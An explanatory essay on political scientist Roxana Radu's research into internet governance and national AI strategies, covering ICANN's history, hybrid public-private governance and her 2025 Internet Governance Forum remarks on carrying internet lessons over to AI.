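# Roxana Radu on global AI governance and the future of the AI summits

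## Radu's career and her account of how the internet came to be governed

Roxana Radu is a political scientist at the University of Oxford who studies how rules for digital technologies are made. She is Associate Professor of Digital Technologies and Public Policy at the Blavatnik School of Government and a fellow of Jesus College. Her main subject is internet governance, which is how people make and apply the shared rules, norms, standards and procedures that shape the internet's development and use. Nobody has authority over the whole field. Engineers, companies, ministries, courts and campaign groups have built up its rules piecemeal since the 1970s, often while disputing one another's right to do so.

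AI poses a similar difficulty, since many governments and firms write rules for it and no single body can settle them. That is the main reason people listen to a specialist in domain names and technical standards on AI. The University of Oxford's undated profile, *Professor Roxana Radu*, lists artificial intelligence among her fields of expertise, along with internet and cyber governance. She has published a study of national AI strategies and, with 29 others, she co-wrote an Oxford memo on the future of the international AI summits.

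According to Jesus College, Oxford, Radu studied political science at the University of Bucharest from 2005 to 2008 and then at Central European University in Budapest, where her master's thesis won a prize. From 2011 to 2016 she did her doctorate at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where several UN agencies that deal with the internet are based. Her supervisor was the global governance scholar Thomas Biersteker, known for his work on how private bodies acquire public authority. The thesis won a Swiss award in 2017 and grew into her first monograph, *Negotiating Internet Governance* (Radu, 2019). In it she thanks her colleagues at DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform, linked organisations that inform diplomats about digital policy.

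By 2019 she was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. The Blavatnik School of Government lists her as a member of the EU Cybersecurity Agency's Advisory Group. According to her Geneva Graduate Institute alumni profile, she has chaired GigaNet, the academic network of internet governance scholars, since 2023. Neither page is dated, so either term may have ended.

Four institutions recur in her work. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the domain name system, the directory that turns a web address into the number computers use to find each other. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a loose group of engineers who write technical standards. It has no formal membership, no fees and no board. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005,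 where governments argued over who should run the internet. It led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that is open to anyone and makes no binding decisions.

### Mechanisms, actors and practices

In her 2019 book, Radu asks how governance emerges in a new field and then takes a settled shape. She argues that earlier scholars mostly assumed the answer was technical need, a powerful state, private initiative or informal networks, and that they tended to study one institution at one moment. She starts instead from the idea that governance exists only insofar as people carry it out, by drafting, meeting, funding and voting, so researchers have to follow those activities over decades to understand it.

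She first divides the internet into six subfields: infrastructure, cybersecurity, legal issues, the digital economy, technology for development, and civil liberties. She then looks at the mechanisms, actors and what she calls anchoring practices in each period.

Radu uses "mechanism of governance" to mean a type of instrument or process that steers behaviour. Her instruments range from hard law, which is binding, to soft law, which makes recommendations, and she sorts them into three categories. The shares below for the first two periods are sums of the finer categories in her data.

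| Mechanism | What it covers | Up to 1993 (25 instruments) | 1994–2004 (74 instruments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal enshrinement | Treaties and binding agreements; court judgments, directives and laws with effect beyond one country | 48% | 27% |
| Institutional solidification | Specialised bodies; strategies and action plans; monitoring and rankings | 28% | 30% |
| Modelling | Declarations, charters and codes of conduct; guidelines, toolkits and model laws | 24% | 43% |

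Only states can sign a treaty, but a company or a campaign group can publish a code of conduct and hope that others follow it. Institutional solidification falls between the two and costs money, usually for at least one salary or a small secretariat. The figures show a drift towards softer instruments, but the first column covers only 25 documents, so its 48 per cent is just 12 of them. The rules of that time also mostly dealt with telecommunications or data protection in general. Radu writes that modelling accounts for the majority of instruments in the second column, followed by legal enshrinement, but by her own numbers modelling accounts for less than half and institutional solidification is slightly ahead of law.

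Her treatment of actors is more conventional. She asks who takes part, whether newcomers get central or marginal roles, and whether they work through existing organisations or found new ones. The more original element is the anchoring practice, a routine way of working that a community's other governance activities come to depend on. People repeat the routine without asking where it came from, newcomers learn it in order to belong, and it subtly determines who has influence. The idea owes much to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how habits reproduce hierarchies.

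Radu assembled a dataset of 311 global and regional instruments dating from 1969 to 2015. She did this mainly between September 2014 and June 2015, starting from two existing surveys of the field and checking them against official websites and the press. For each instrument she recorded the year, the origin, the type of mechanism, whether it was global or regional, and whether it dealt with the internet specifically or only in passing. She also read founding documents, mailing lists and transcripts closely, and over seven years took part in more than two dozen international processes and meetings. Her narrative continues to September 2018.

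The dataset leaves out national policies, except those that proved critical for the internet as a whole, and counts only formal outcomes, though much of the internet runs on informal arrangements. Radu cites a survey of 142,210 agreements between networks to carry each other's traffic, of which 0.49 per cent were in writing. The dataset therefore tracks changes in public rule-making but cannot measure the balance between public and private power. To assess that balance, she relies on history and her own observation. The weakness of her observation is that she belonged to the community she was describing. On contested points she went back to original documents and asked other experts. The documents are the better safeguard, because most of the experts came from the same community.

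### Requests for comments

Her first period, from 1969 to 1994, begins with ARPANET, an experimental network funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a recent graduate of the University of California, Los Angeles, had to write down some early ideas about how the connected computers should communicate. Nobody had put him or his fellow students in charge, and he worried about seeming to claim authority, so he called the note, and every note after it, a Request for Comments, whether its contents were formal or informal. He expected the practice to last a few months.

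Email did not exist yet, so Crocker mailed a copy to the head of each research group, who photocopied it for the rest. The first note was an unfinished draft with open questions and diagrams, which others were invited to improve. Its proposers sought no patents or payment. When the IETF formed in 1986, it took over the series as its way of making standards. A proposal needed "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement and proof that it worked. Chairs sometimes gauged agreement by asking people to hum. Adoption was voluntary, as it is now, and manufacturers followed the standards because their equipment had to work with everyone else's.

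Radu sees this as governance before anyone called it that. A habit that began with a student's nervousness became a source of authority, and each new generation of engineers learned from it what counted as a good argument. She also notes that the early community was small, English-speaking and mostly male, and that access depended on a government contract or a university post. The community depended on public money too. The National Science Foundation, the US agency for civilian research, spent $200 million on the successor network, NSFNET, between 1986 and 1995. The community could work informally partly because the state funded it and American regulators left computer services almost free of rules.

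### The creation of ICANN

That arrangement came under strain once domain names became worth money. The National Science Foundation closed NSFNET in April 1995 and left the traffic to commercial carriers. The same year it allowed Network Solutions, the company that registered domain names, to charge $100 for the first two years of a registration. Applications for .com names rose from about 200 a month in January 1993 to more than 200,000 a month five years later. Speculators registered other people's trademarks, and the owners sued. Yet one computer scientist, Jon Postel of the University of Southern California, still decided which endings could exist and kept the master records under a government contract.

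Postel proposed 150 new domain endings. After harsh criticism, a committee with members from trademark groups and UN agencies cut the number to seven and designed a council of registrars based in Geneva. More than 220 organisations signed up to the plan, but the US government opposed it. In January 1998 Postel had eight of the twelve regional root servers, the machines at the top of the directory, take their instructions from his office instead of Network Solutions. Users noticed nothing, but senior American officials made him reverse the change, and a week later the Commerce Department published its own plan. In September Postel's group incorporated ICANN, and the department signed agreements with it.

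ICANN entrenched the second of Radu's anchoring practices, multistakeholder participation, in which governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society take part in the same process. It sorted its participants into constituencies and gave governments an advisory committee. Although its first chair, Esther Dyson, insisted that ICANN "governs the plumbing, not the people", it also dealt with who owned a domain name, and its procedure for trademark disputes bound every registrar.

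Radu treats the practice as an answer to a problem of legitimacy. A handful of people were making decisions for the world, and a display of many kinds of participants made this easier to accept. But governments of developing countries took no part in the founding negotiations, and civil society had little influence on them. In 2000 ICANN let anyone with an email and a postal address register to elect five of its directors. 176,837 people registered and about 30,000 voted, and ICANN then dropped the idea. The Commerce Department kept the final say over changes to the root until September 2016, though it had planned to give it up after two years.

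### The UN summit and its experts

Governments that had played no part in this settlement raised it at the UN. The World Summit on the Information Society was meant to deal with technology and development, but the European Union, Brazil, a group of NGOs and others gradually pushed internet governance onto its agenda. By the Geneva meeting in December 2003, it had become the hardest item. One camp wanted joint control by governments, the other wanted private leadership, and several delegations objected that the US government already had a privilege that other governments lacked.

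Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, responded by setting up the Working Group on Internet Governance. Its forty members served as individuals. About 44 per cent came from governments, and about a quarter were active in ICANN, which also helped to fund the group. The secretariat consulted openly on the membership, then chose the members informally. After four rounds of public hearings, the group drafted its report in 72 hours at a château outside Geneva.

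The group agreed to define internet governance as the work of governments, business and civil society "in their respective roles". The wording borrowed from an academic definition of international regimes, and the Tunis summit adopted it unchanged. The members could not agree on who should control the internet's core functions. They proposed four models of oversight, which the chair, Nitin Desai, called "four equally beautiful brides". Three of them would have replaced ICANN or ended the Commerce Department's supervision. On 30 June 2005, before the group's report appeared, the US government announced that it would keep authorising changes to the root. The Tunis summit endorsed none of the models and created the Internet Governance Forum, where critics could keep raising the question of control but had no power to decide it.

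Radu treats the working group as the model for a third anchoring practice, the ad hoc expert group, which spread through the field between 2005 and 2015. Such groups restart stalled negotiations because expertise gives their compromises legitimacy. They are also temporary, repeatedly draw on the same senior figures, and seldom propose anything that would unsettle the main players. This account is persuasive for the working group itself, but the general category is more loosely defined. One of her examples, at the Council of Europe, had five members, while another, at the UN's telecommunication agency, had more than 150. International organisations in other fields also appoint expert groups all the time, so the practice is less particular to the internet than the Request for Comments is.

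### The multistakeholder myth

In late 2019 Matthias Kettemann and Stephan Dreyer published *Busted!*, a collection of short pieces on fifty common beliefs about the internet. Radu's piece, which appears in full in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Dr Roxana Radu contributes to 'Busted!'*, disputes the belief that internet governance has always been multistakeholder. She writes that the US government alone decided to fund, create and privatise the network. Multistakeholder practice began only in the mid-1990s, with the negotiations over domain names, and even then the participants were carrying out guidance from the Commerce Department. Many of the more than 300 international instruments that now apply to the internet come from governments only or from industry only.

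She also criticises the promise of participation "on an equal footing". A company with a full-time policy staff has a better chance of shaping the outcome of a meeting than a volunteer from a small charity, even if both have the same right to speak. She thinks the practice favours a few interests and then helps to legitimise the result. She points out that the UN texts never promised equality. They refer to "respective roles and responsibilities", and the Tunis summit reserved policy authority for states.

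How far Radu's argument holds depends on what "multistakeholder" means. If it means only that people from different sectors worked together, the myth is partly true, because academics, contractors and officials built ARPANET jointly, and Radu's own book calls such arrangements hybrid. If it means that they also had a recognised share in the decisions, she is right. The events of January 1998 are strong evidence for this, because the most respected engineer in the field tested his authority against the US government's and lost within days.

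"Alone" is still a little too strong. In 1988 the Commerce Department called for government computers to adopt a rival set of networking standards, OSI, after August 1990. The internet's engineers kept using the protocols they had already built. This shows that the government could fund a practice without being able to redirect it at will, though it does not refute Radu's essay, because Washington had paid for those protocols too.

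The critique also leaves open what should replace the practice. Supporters of multistakeholder meetings see them as a form of participatory democracy, and many fear that government control would increase censorship. Many developing countries opposed leaving intergovernmental bodies because they would lose the one place where each state has one vote. In the essay, Radu corrects the history and notes that later meetings have proposed better procedures, but she does not discuss the case for a treaty.

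### Companies, states and AI

By the time Radu finished the book, the old dispute over the root had ended and power had shifted to a few internet companies. She writes that after 2015 these companies became stronger than ever, and their investment choices came to decide the network's technical future. The legal basis for this was a 1996 US statute that freed online services from most liability for what their users post. She calls that protection a cornerstone of private governing because it left companies to set the rules of conduct on their own platforms. Their terms of service then served many of the purposes that law serves elsewhere. By 2018 regulators were responding with competition fines, tax rules and data protection law.

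Meanwhile, states were reasserting themselves. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries voted for a revised telecommunications treaty that critics saw as a route to government control of the internet, and 55 voted against it. The split was largely between developing and developed countries. After 2015, China, Russia and India strengthened their national approaches and proposed alternative global principles, while other countries passed privacy and security laws that reached beyond their borders. Biersteker had argued in earlier work that states can take back authority they have let private bodies exercise, though this gets harder the longer they wait. Radu, his former student, finds many instances of this in cybersecurity and data protection. She also observes that trust in multistakeholder partnerships had declined.

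Artificial intelligence is a side subject in the book. Radu treats it as one of several technologies, built on top of the internet, that strain laws written for the offline world. It also appears in the early history, since the defence agency behind ARPANET sponsored AI research at MIT and Carnegie Tech, at first for its own sake and later for military use. In her introduction, Radu writes that some current debates, including those about AI, recall the search for a legal and ethical framework in the early 1990s, and that knowing what answers people gave then, and how others contested them, will help with today's dilemmas. In the sixth chapter she extends the comparison to the years after 2015, looking at AI strategies, market dynamics and the negotiation of norms for state conduct online to see what large companies and influential states were doing with their power.

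## What national AI strategies show about who governs AI

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out how a country plans to develop, use and govern AI. Canada published the first comprehensive one in March 2017, and by the end of 2025 there were 95, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). These strategies are relevant to Radu's interests because a government that writes one has to indicate which work it will do itself and which it will leave to companies. Her book touched on them only in passing, but she has since studied them in a 2021 article and, in 2026, in a handbook chapter and a survey for the World Bank.

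### The first twelve strategies

In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), Radu asked how states choose to design AI governance. She compared the national AI strategies of Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. She took every national strategy released by February 2019 that existed in English, and excluded general digital plans, such as Denmark's, in which AI was one technology among several. She then searched the texts for words like "public", "industry" and "responsibility" and read the passages around them closely. This method, called qualitative content analysis, depends heavily on the reader's judgement.

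The selection of twelve strategies leans towards rich countries. Radu notes that the early adopters were mostly developed countries, but not all were. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates Mauritius's strategy to 2018, and the selection does not include it.

Radu's central idea is hybrid governance, in which public and private bodies make and run rules together. It goes further than outsourcing, where a government hands a company a defined task. The scholars she draws on distinguish state hierarchies, which pursue the public interest, from markets, which pursue profit, and networks, which mix goals. A hybrid body combines several of these forms, so it is hard to tell whose purposes it serves. Radu looked for hybridity in how each government approached regulation and in the roles it gave public and private actors.

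Radu found that industry figures took part in drafting several national AI strategies. In South Korea, a former start-up entrepreneur, Chang Byung-gyu, led a committee of 25 private-sector representatives and five officials. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, worked with the Finnish drafters, and Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook contributed to Britain's AI Sector Deal. Some governments held long consultations, while others left the writing to a small group. Radu argues that where industry dominates the drafting, public and private interests start to mix at that stage, before the balance of power between them is settled.

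Most of the twelve governments planned a council or committee to monitor AI. Britain had an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Germany a Data Ethics Commission, and Singapore an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. According to Radu, industry generally supplied at least a third of the members of these bodies. Academics and companies together dominated them, and campaign groups had a smaller role. The mandates were vague about which body performs which task, a problem Radu calls "functional indetermination". She complains that the strategies never made clear "who makes the rules and for how long".

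All the strategies except the Chinese and American ones stressed ethical principles, and governments set very few limits on what developers could do. Radu concluded that governments had chosen an "ethics-oriented rather than rule-based" arrangement, which she called "purposeful design" in the abstract of a talk at Koç University in Istanbul.

The evidence that governments chose hybrid governance deliberately is weaker than the evidence that governance is hybrid. Radu infers a deliberate choice largely from the similar, loosely defined bodies that very different countries ended up with. But governments might also have copied one another, or have been in a hurry and unsure what to do. The strategies contain too little detail about how officials drafted them to rule this out. Radu's conclusion is more cautious than the abstracts, since it attributes hybridity partly to government intention and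 partly to the speed of the technology.

### The French case

France delegated the writing of its strategy to one person. The strategy focused state efforts on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. It deliberately left out banking and insurance, where private firms were already developing AI and "any State involvement in it would be undesirable".

Within the chosen sectors, the strategy called for the state to act rather like a technology company. Because digital markets tend to produce one dominant platform, it proposed that public authorities build their own platforms before a private firm could capture the value. Radu reads this as a government moving towards private-sector reasoning. The drafters saw the risk that companies would co-opt the state, but they treated the companies' methods as normal.

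Existing ministries were to coordinate the work, with help from a shared centre of 30 specialists. The strategy also called for an international group of experts on ethics and for a European agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that funded ARPANET. Ethics was "lagging behind practice", but people would not accept AI without it.

France's AI strategy is a good example of hybrid governance because it pursued public aims by commercial methods. It is a poorer example of functional indetermination because it stated which sectors were for the state and which were for the market, and explained why. However, it left open who would set the rules within each sector.

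### The revised strategies

In the conference paper *The second generation of national AI strategies*, Radu (2024) listed eight countries that had updated their strategies by August 2024: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. She examined whether the new documents strengthened hybrid governance or reflected "AI nationalism", a phrase she took from *The Economist*.

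Her handbook chapter, *AI governance pathways* (2026), covers second-generation strategies from 2020 to 2023. Again using qualitative content analysis, she compares how four countries that pioneered these revised strategies approached regulation and international collaboration. All four promoted a "whole-of-government" vision, in which AI involves every department, and had a more mature view of its geopolitical, economic and social effects. They preferred soft law and frameworks that favour innovation. Radu concludes that, despite their differences, the four countries are shaping "increasingly convergent pathways" to international AI governance.

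Radu does find convergence, but only among four pioneers and in a period that ended in 2023. Agreement on soft law also commits governments to little, since two countries that both prefer guidelines can still write incompatible ones. In a broader test, Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies by their goals, the means of reaching them and the principles they invoked. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, yet the strategies still diverged on human rights, public participation in governance and principles such as diversity and inclusion. This supports Radu's account of the general direction, but it also suggests that the convergence is shallow, because an endorsement of ethical AI that nearly all governments share is little guide to what any of them will do.

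### The 2026 survey

Radu's broadest study of the subject is *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies*, a working paper that the Blavatnik School of Government announced on 25 August 2026. The World Bank lists it as a background paper for its *World Development Report 2026*, which cites it in a note on the fragmentation of AI governance.

A related paper, Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026), was on the September programme of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), an association of political scientists. By her count, more than 80 countries released official strategies between 2017 and mid-2025. From a dataset of strategies issued between January 2018 and June 2025 she analysed 25 countries, drawn from different regions and income levels. She examined each one under eight headings:

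- use of AI in the public sector
- ethics and responsible AI
- regulation
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation
- public investment and funding
- the business environment
- workforce and skills

The resulting matrix shows where countries agree, where they differ and what they leave out. The analysis is still qualitative, but its fixed headings make the comparison easier for others to check than the 2021 keyword searches.

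All 25 governments face the same broad problems, such as retraining workers and governing data, but their solutions differ. They give sustained emphasis to research capacity and computing infrastructure, and rely mainly on public-private partnerships for the investment. Their measures to stimulate demand vary much more. Some plan extensive subsidies, tax credits for small firms or requirements for public bodies to buy AI, while others do little more than mention the idea.

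Radu also finds sharp differences over technical standards and over efforts to localise hardware. On standards, a minority of states say they want to lead, while most defer to existing international standards and so will apply technical rules that others wrote. A few strategies have sections on "green AI", but the large majority plan to deploy the technology without accounting for its ecological effects.

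Radu concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm" still dominates, "backed by hybrid governance configurations". Under this paradigm, the state supports companies and brings AI into its own services. The continuity with 2021 is striking because the new sample is much larger and more varied. However, the two studies measure hybridity somewhat differently. In 2021 Radu looked at who wrote the strategies and who sat on the oversight bodies, and the eight headings of the 2026 study include neither. The clearest sign of hybridity in the newer findings is joint investment, but a government can fund a data centre with a company without giving that company a say in the rules.

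The paper's abstract presents the results by theme, with no breakdown by income or region, so it doesn't show whether poorer countries plan differently. The OECD partly answers this for Africa, where strategies commonly aim at economic diversification, skills and domestic technical capacity, and often single out agriculture, health, education and public administration. The 2021 article ended by calling for work on developing countries, and the wider sample is an obvious improvement. But because the 25 countries were chosen to cover a range, they are a better guide to how much strategies vary than to how common any one policy is among the other 55 or more.

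### Intentions and practice

A strategy is evidence of what a government wanted to announce at a particular moment. The choice of document can also change the result of a comparison. *How countries write their AI futures*, another comparison of strategies, places the United States in a "growth-oriented" group based on its 2025 Action Plan. The legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are also official American policy, would have put it in a different group.

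The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 128 of 135 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but that implementation was uneven. *Fault Lines* (2026) describes problems in Britain that the national strategy does not reveal: public bodies adopt systems for auditing algorithms only sporadically, and front-line health staff are sceptical of AI and overburdened.

The documents are more reliable evidence of which bodies a government planned, which sectors it claimed and which subjects it avoided, and Radu's best-supported findings are of this kind. The documents cannot show whether a council full of company representatives gave different advice from one without them, so a researcher would need minutes, interviews or a comparison of decisions to find out.

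The *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) looks more closely at practice. Between May 2024 and December 2025, state auditors from countries including Lithuania, Poland and Switzerland compared national preparedness using a common set of more than 92 questions. They found that strategies led to action more effectively where it was clear who was responsible for the policy and how ministries would coordinate. Radu had warned that vague roles make accountability difficult, and the audit suggests that they also make strategies harder to carry out.

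Drafting may also be opening up to more people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) says the Canadian government reports consulting more than 11,000 people for the strategy it released in June 2026. That is far more than a committee of 30, but we can't tell from the number whose suggestions made it into the final text.

### Other ways to sort the strategies

*The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023) sorts 31 national AI strategies by what the state proposes to do. It combines close reading with topic modelling, a statistical technique for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. The study groups thirteen state functions, from research funding to national security, into three roles: development, control and promotion. Every strategy contains all three, in different proportions. Post-Soviet and East Asian countries lean towards development, with heavy state involvement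 in innovation. EU countries lean towards control, while Britain, the United States and Ireland lean towards promotion, with the private sector in the lead.

Radu saw little institutional variation among her twelve countries, whereas this classification identifies distinct regional styles. Both can be right about South Korea, since a state can be heavily involved in innovation under a plan that businesspeople helped to write. They are harder to reconcile on the EU. Radu found very few restrictions on AI "from China to Germany", but according to the 2023 study, the European texts reflect the EU's hard line on regulation. Timing explains some of the difference, because Radu's selection closed in February 2019. The categories also contribute, because "hybrid" describes almost any mixture of public and private effort and so captures what China and Germany have in common better than how they differ.

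Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) read 22 European AI strategies as emotional narratives in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*. They argue that the strategies attach social values to AI, tie it to national identity, and then contrast fear with hope to make action seem urgent. They cite Radu on the rhetoric of a "global AI race", but argue that studying key terms and governance frameworks cannot explain how a strategy persuades people.

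Unlike Radu, Bucher and colleagues also observed three drafting committees over six months and interviewed participants. They report that drafters deliberately crafted the normative message, for the general public as well as for policymakers. This is better evidence of intention than a finished document, but it concerns the rhetoric and does not establish that anyone planned to leave the division of power vague. They acknowledge that policy texts did not let them trace effects on behaviour.

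### From ethics to binding law

The 2021 article's finding that states preferred ethics to rules has dated the most. In May 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as health, employment and policing. The World Bank counts six economies outside the EU that have since passed AI laws covering all sectors, including Japan and South Korea. Those two countries and the four under the EU's act (Finland, France, Germany and Sweden) make up half of Radu's twelve.

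These laws differ widely. Japan's has no penalties and relies on naming and shaming. South Korea's treats high-risk sectors much as the EU's does but prohibits nothing. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products. The World Bank attributes the wider push to simplify the act to worries about competitiveness, industry pressure, late technical standards and the difficulty of applying it nationally. More than 40 civil society organisations protested.

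Laws, like strategies, can mislead a researcher. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that legal form and practical force differ in Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. An example from older digital law is the €20 million fine that the Italian data protection authority imposed on the American facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2022, which remains unenforced.

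Radu's broader claim about hybrid governance has held up better. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach certain levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the European Commission has asked standards organisations to specify what this means in practice. Technical committees therefore supply much of the content of a legal duty. The World Bank observes that a few experts and companies often shape such standards, while civil society groups and officials from developing countries struggle to find the time to take part.

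## What Radu takes from internet governance for AI, and the part of the United Nations

The technical committees that fill in the details of the EU's AI Act are setting standards of behaviour, and so are many bodies with no legal role. Political scientists call a shared standard of behaviour a norm, whether or not a law backs it, and they call a person or body that tries to get a new one accepted a norm entrepreneur. In a much-cited 1998 article, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms usually spread: entrepreneurs win over a few followers, others join, and eventually people comply out of habit.

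### How norms form on the internet

In *Normfare*, Radu, Kettemann and colleagues (2021) use the word "normfare" for the internet's version of this process, in which many actors persistently develop norms of many kinds in response to the internet's problems. The norms can be public or private, formal or informal, and some take effect through the technology itself. For instance, a rule against harassment might come from a parliament, a platform's terms of service or the design of a messaging app, and the versions may conflict.

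The article introduced a special issue of the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, with Radu as lead editor. The issue's nine research papers cover subjects from China's role in mobile internet standards to the cybersecurity talks at the UN, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Special issue on Normfare* (2021). One of them, *The Technology We Choose to Create* by the anthropologist Corinne Cath, follows a norm that its supporters published but did not get people to use.

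In October 2014 two human rights advocates proposed that the IETF consider how its technical standards affect human rights. They set up a group in the IETF's research arm, with about 75 active participants split roughly evenly between companies, campaign groups and universities. After three years the group published its guidelines as RFC 8280, in the Request for Comments series that Steve Crocker began in 1969. Nobody could call the document illegitimate, because the advocates had followed the engineers' own procedure, but few engineers used it.

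Cath interviewed 65 people and took part in 14 IETF meetings, nine of them online. She found that engineers believed they should not prescribe how others use their technology. They told her that standards are voluntary and that the IETF is not "the protocol police". Engineers and advocates also used the same words differently. The engineers mostly used "connectivity" to mean machines exchanging data, while the advocates used it to mean people reaching one another. Some engineers feared that talk of human rights would make the IETF more like an intergovernmental body. RFC 8492, one of the few later standards with a human rights section, used that section to liken a password system to the right to bear arms.

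The scholars Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei blamed the advocates for exaggerating how much protocols can affect society, while Cath puts more weight on the engineers' culture. Her interviews are good evidence of what engineers thought, but commercial interest may have mattered as much as culture. One engineer told her that connectivity "is about money". Cath also helped write RFC 8280, which gave her unusual access and may have made her somewhat sympathetic to the document.

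The IETF did, however, accept a political value in 2014, when it agreed that its protocols should resist mass surveillance. The document classed surveillance as a technical attack. Some participants thought this went too far, and one engineer defended it by saying that the group had followed its open consensus process. The contrast with the values the IETF rejected suggests that engineers are more likely to accept a norm when its supporters can present it as an engineering problem.

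Three years after the special issue, Radu, Nanni and Shahin (2024) reported in *New challenges in Internet governance* that disputes over norms had not faded. Campaigners and young people were now mostly trying to change procedures and roles inside existing bodies, and seldom trying to replace those bodies. Governments were the most successful at getting what they wanted. Some African governments, for example, bought infrastructure from both American and Chinese suppliers to avoid depending on either country.

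### Radu at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum

On 25 June 2025 Radu joined an Internet Governance Forum session by video link. Two of the forum's standing groups organised the session to ask which internet principles could apply to AI. One group works on core internet values and the other on network neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Radu made a five-minute comment and a short closing remark, according to the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025).

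Radu said that AI governance had produced a mass of ethical guidelines in five or six years. People in internet governance, by contrast, had spent 30 years putting the field's values into technical, policy and legal standards, and were still refining the resulting practices "day by day". The argument follows from her book's focus on practices, since a principle matters little until it changes what engineers and officials routinely do.

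The contrast is generally fair, but RFC 8280 fits it poorly, because in that case the internet's engineers had a set of published principles and mostly ignored them. AI governance had also moved further than she acknowledged. The EU had adopted the AI Act a year earlier, though most of its duties were not yet in force.

Radu named four areas where internet governance and AI governance could learn from each other. The first was market concentration. She asked how to define AI's "gatekeepers" when so few companies own the technology and the infrastructure. Internet regulators faced a similar problem with broadband providers, which could favour their own services, and responded with network neutrality rules.

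Other speakers explained why those rules are hard to reuse. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), a fuller record of the session, includes remarks by Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator. She pointed out that a chatbot gives its user one answer, while a search engine offers hundreds of pages. ARCEP was therefore studying whether a duty not to discriminate could extend to AI models and how they select content. Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, doubted that network neutrality would transfer to AI, because AI systems are not neutral.

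Radu's next concern was unequal participation, both between types of stakeholder and between parts of the world. Internet governance offers more warnings than solutions here, as her own criticism of multistakeholder claims shows. The 2024 article by Radu and colleagues cites research showing that diversity falls closer to the forums that decide how the infrastructure works. Hadia Elminiawi, who spoke about Africa, said that many countries are short of electricity, broadband and data centres, which are more basic obstacles than a lack of seats at meetings.

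Radu said that data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, was a lesson from more than 40 years of experience in internet governance. AI developers do the reverse, collecting data without knowing what it is for, in case machine analysis turns up a use for it later. She is right about the conflict, but European data protection rules still require minimisation and apply to AI companies too. She may also give the internet too much credit. Advertising companies built much of the commercial web on collecting as much data as they could, so minimisation was a legal principle long before it was a common practice, if it ever became one.

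Her last concern was technical standards. She said large AI companies tend to develop their own and share them through APIs, the interfaces that connect outside software to their systems. For the internet, a broad community negotiates standards, which companies then adopt voluntarily. The difference matters because whoever controls an interface can change its terms, and everyone who has built on it must adapt.

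Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and works for Google, had just praised two new standards for AI agents, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol. The AI company Anthropic created the first and Google the second, which fits Radu's description. Both companies have since handed them to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Radu did not mention this middle course, in which outsiders can help maintain a standard whose basic design one company chose. Negotiated standards also have a weakness, because the companies that can afford to send experts to the meetings often dominate the negotiations.

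### Would companies and states take part?

Several people in the session doubted that internet governance was a good guide for governing AI. Radu spoke only once more, to say that not everything applies but "we shouldn't reinvent the wheel". Any fuller reply therefore has to come from her published work.

William Drake, a scholar of communications policy and a veteran of the WSIS debates, asked where there was real demand for international AI rules. Telephone networks had to connect across borders and radio signals had to avoid interfering with each other, so governments had reason to agree even when they disliked one another's politics. He could not see which parts of AI require such coordination. AI also has a huge range of uses, from medicine to the environment, whereas the internet had a fairly limited set of network operators. He did not expect American and Chinese companies to join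 an "AI engineering task force" and hum their approval of voluntary standards.

Drake's objection applies mainly to Radu's hope for negotiated standards, and her book partly supports him, since manufacturers adopted IETF standards out of technical need. But her history also includes rules that didn't arise from technical need. Trademark owners created the demand for ICANN's dispute procedure, though the network was running well. The idea of a norm entrepreneur helps explain such rules, because it treats demand as something people can build. But we can't tell from it which AI rules will find such backers, or whether the backers will be strong enough.

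Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI. That is a more definite purpose than the general appeals to values that Drake disliked. But Chatham House adds that the plan needs the United States and China, whose reluctance was one of Drake's main points.

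Alejandro Pisanty, a former ICANN board member, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves, meet with their customers and possible competitors, and help pay for the arrangement. His question applies to Radu's points on market concentration and standards, since both depend on powerful companies giving something up. As a possible answer, Pisanty pointed to the domain name companies, which he said joined negotiations because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules.

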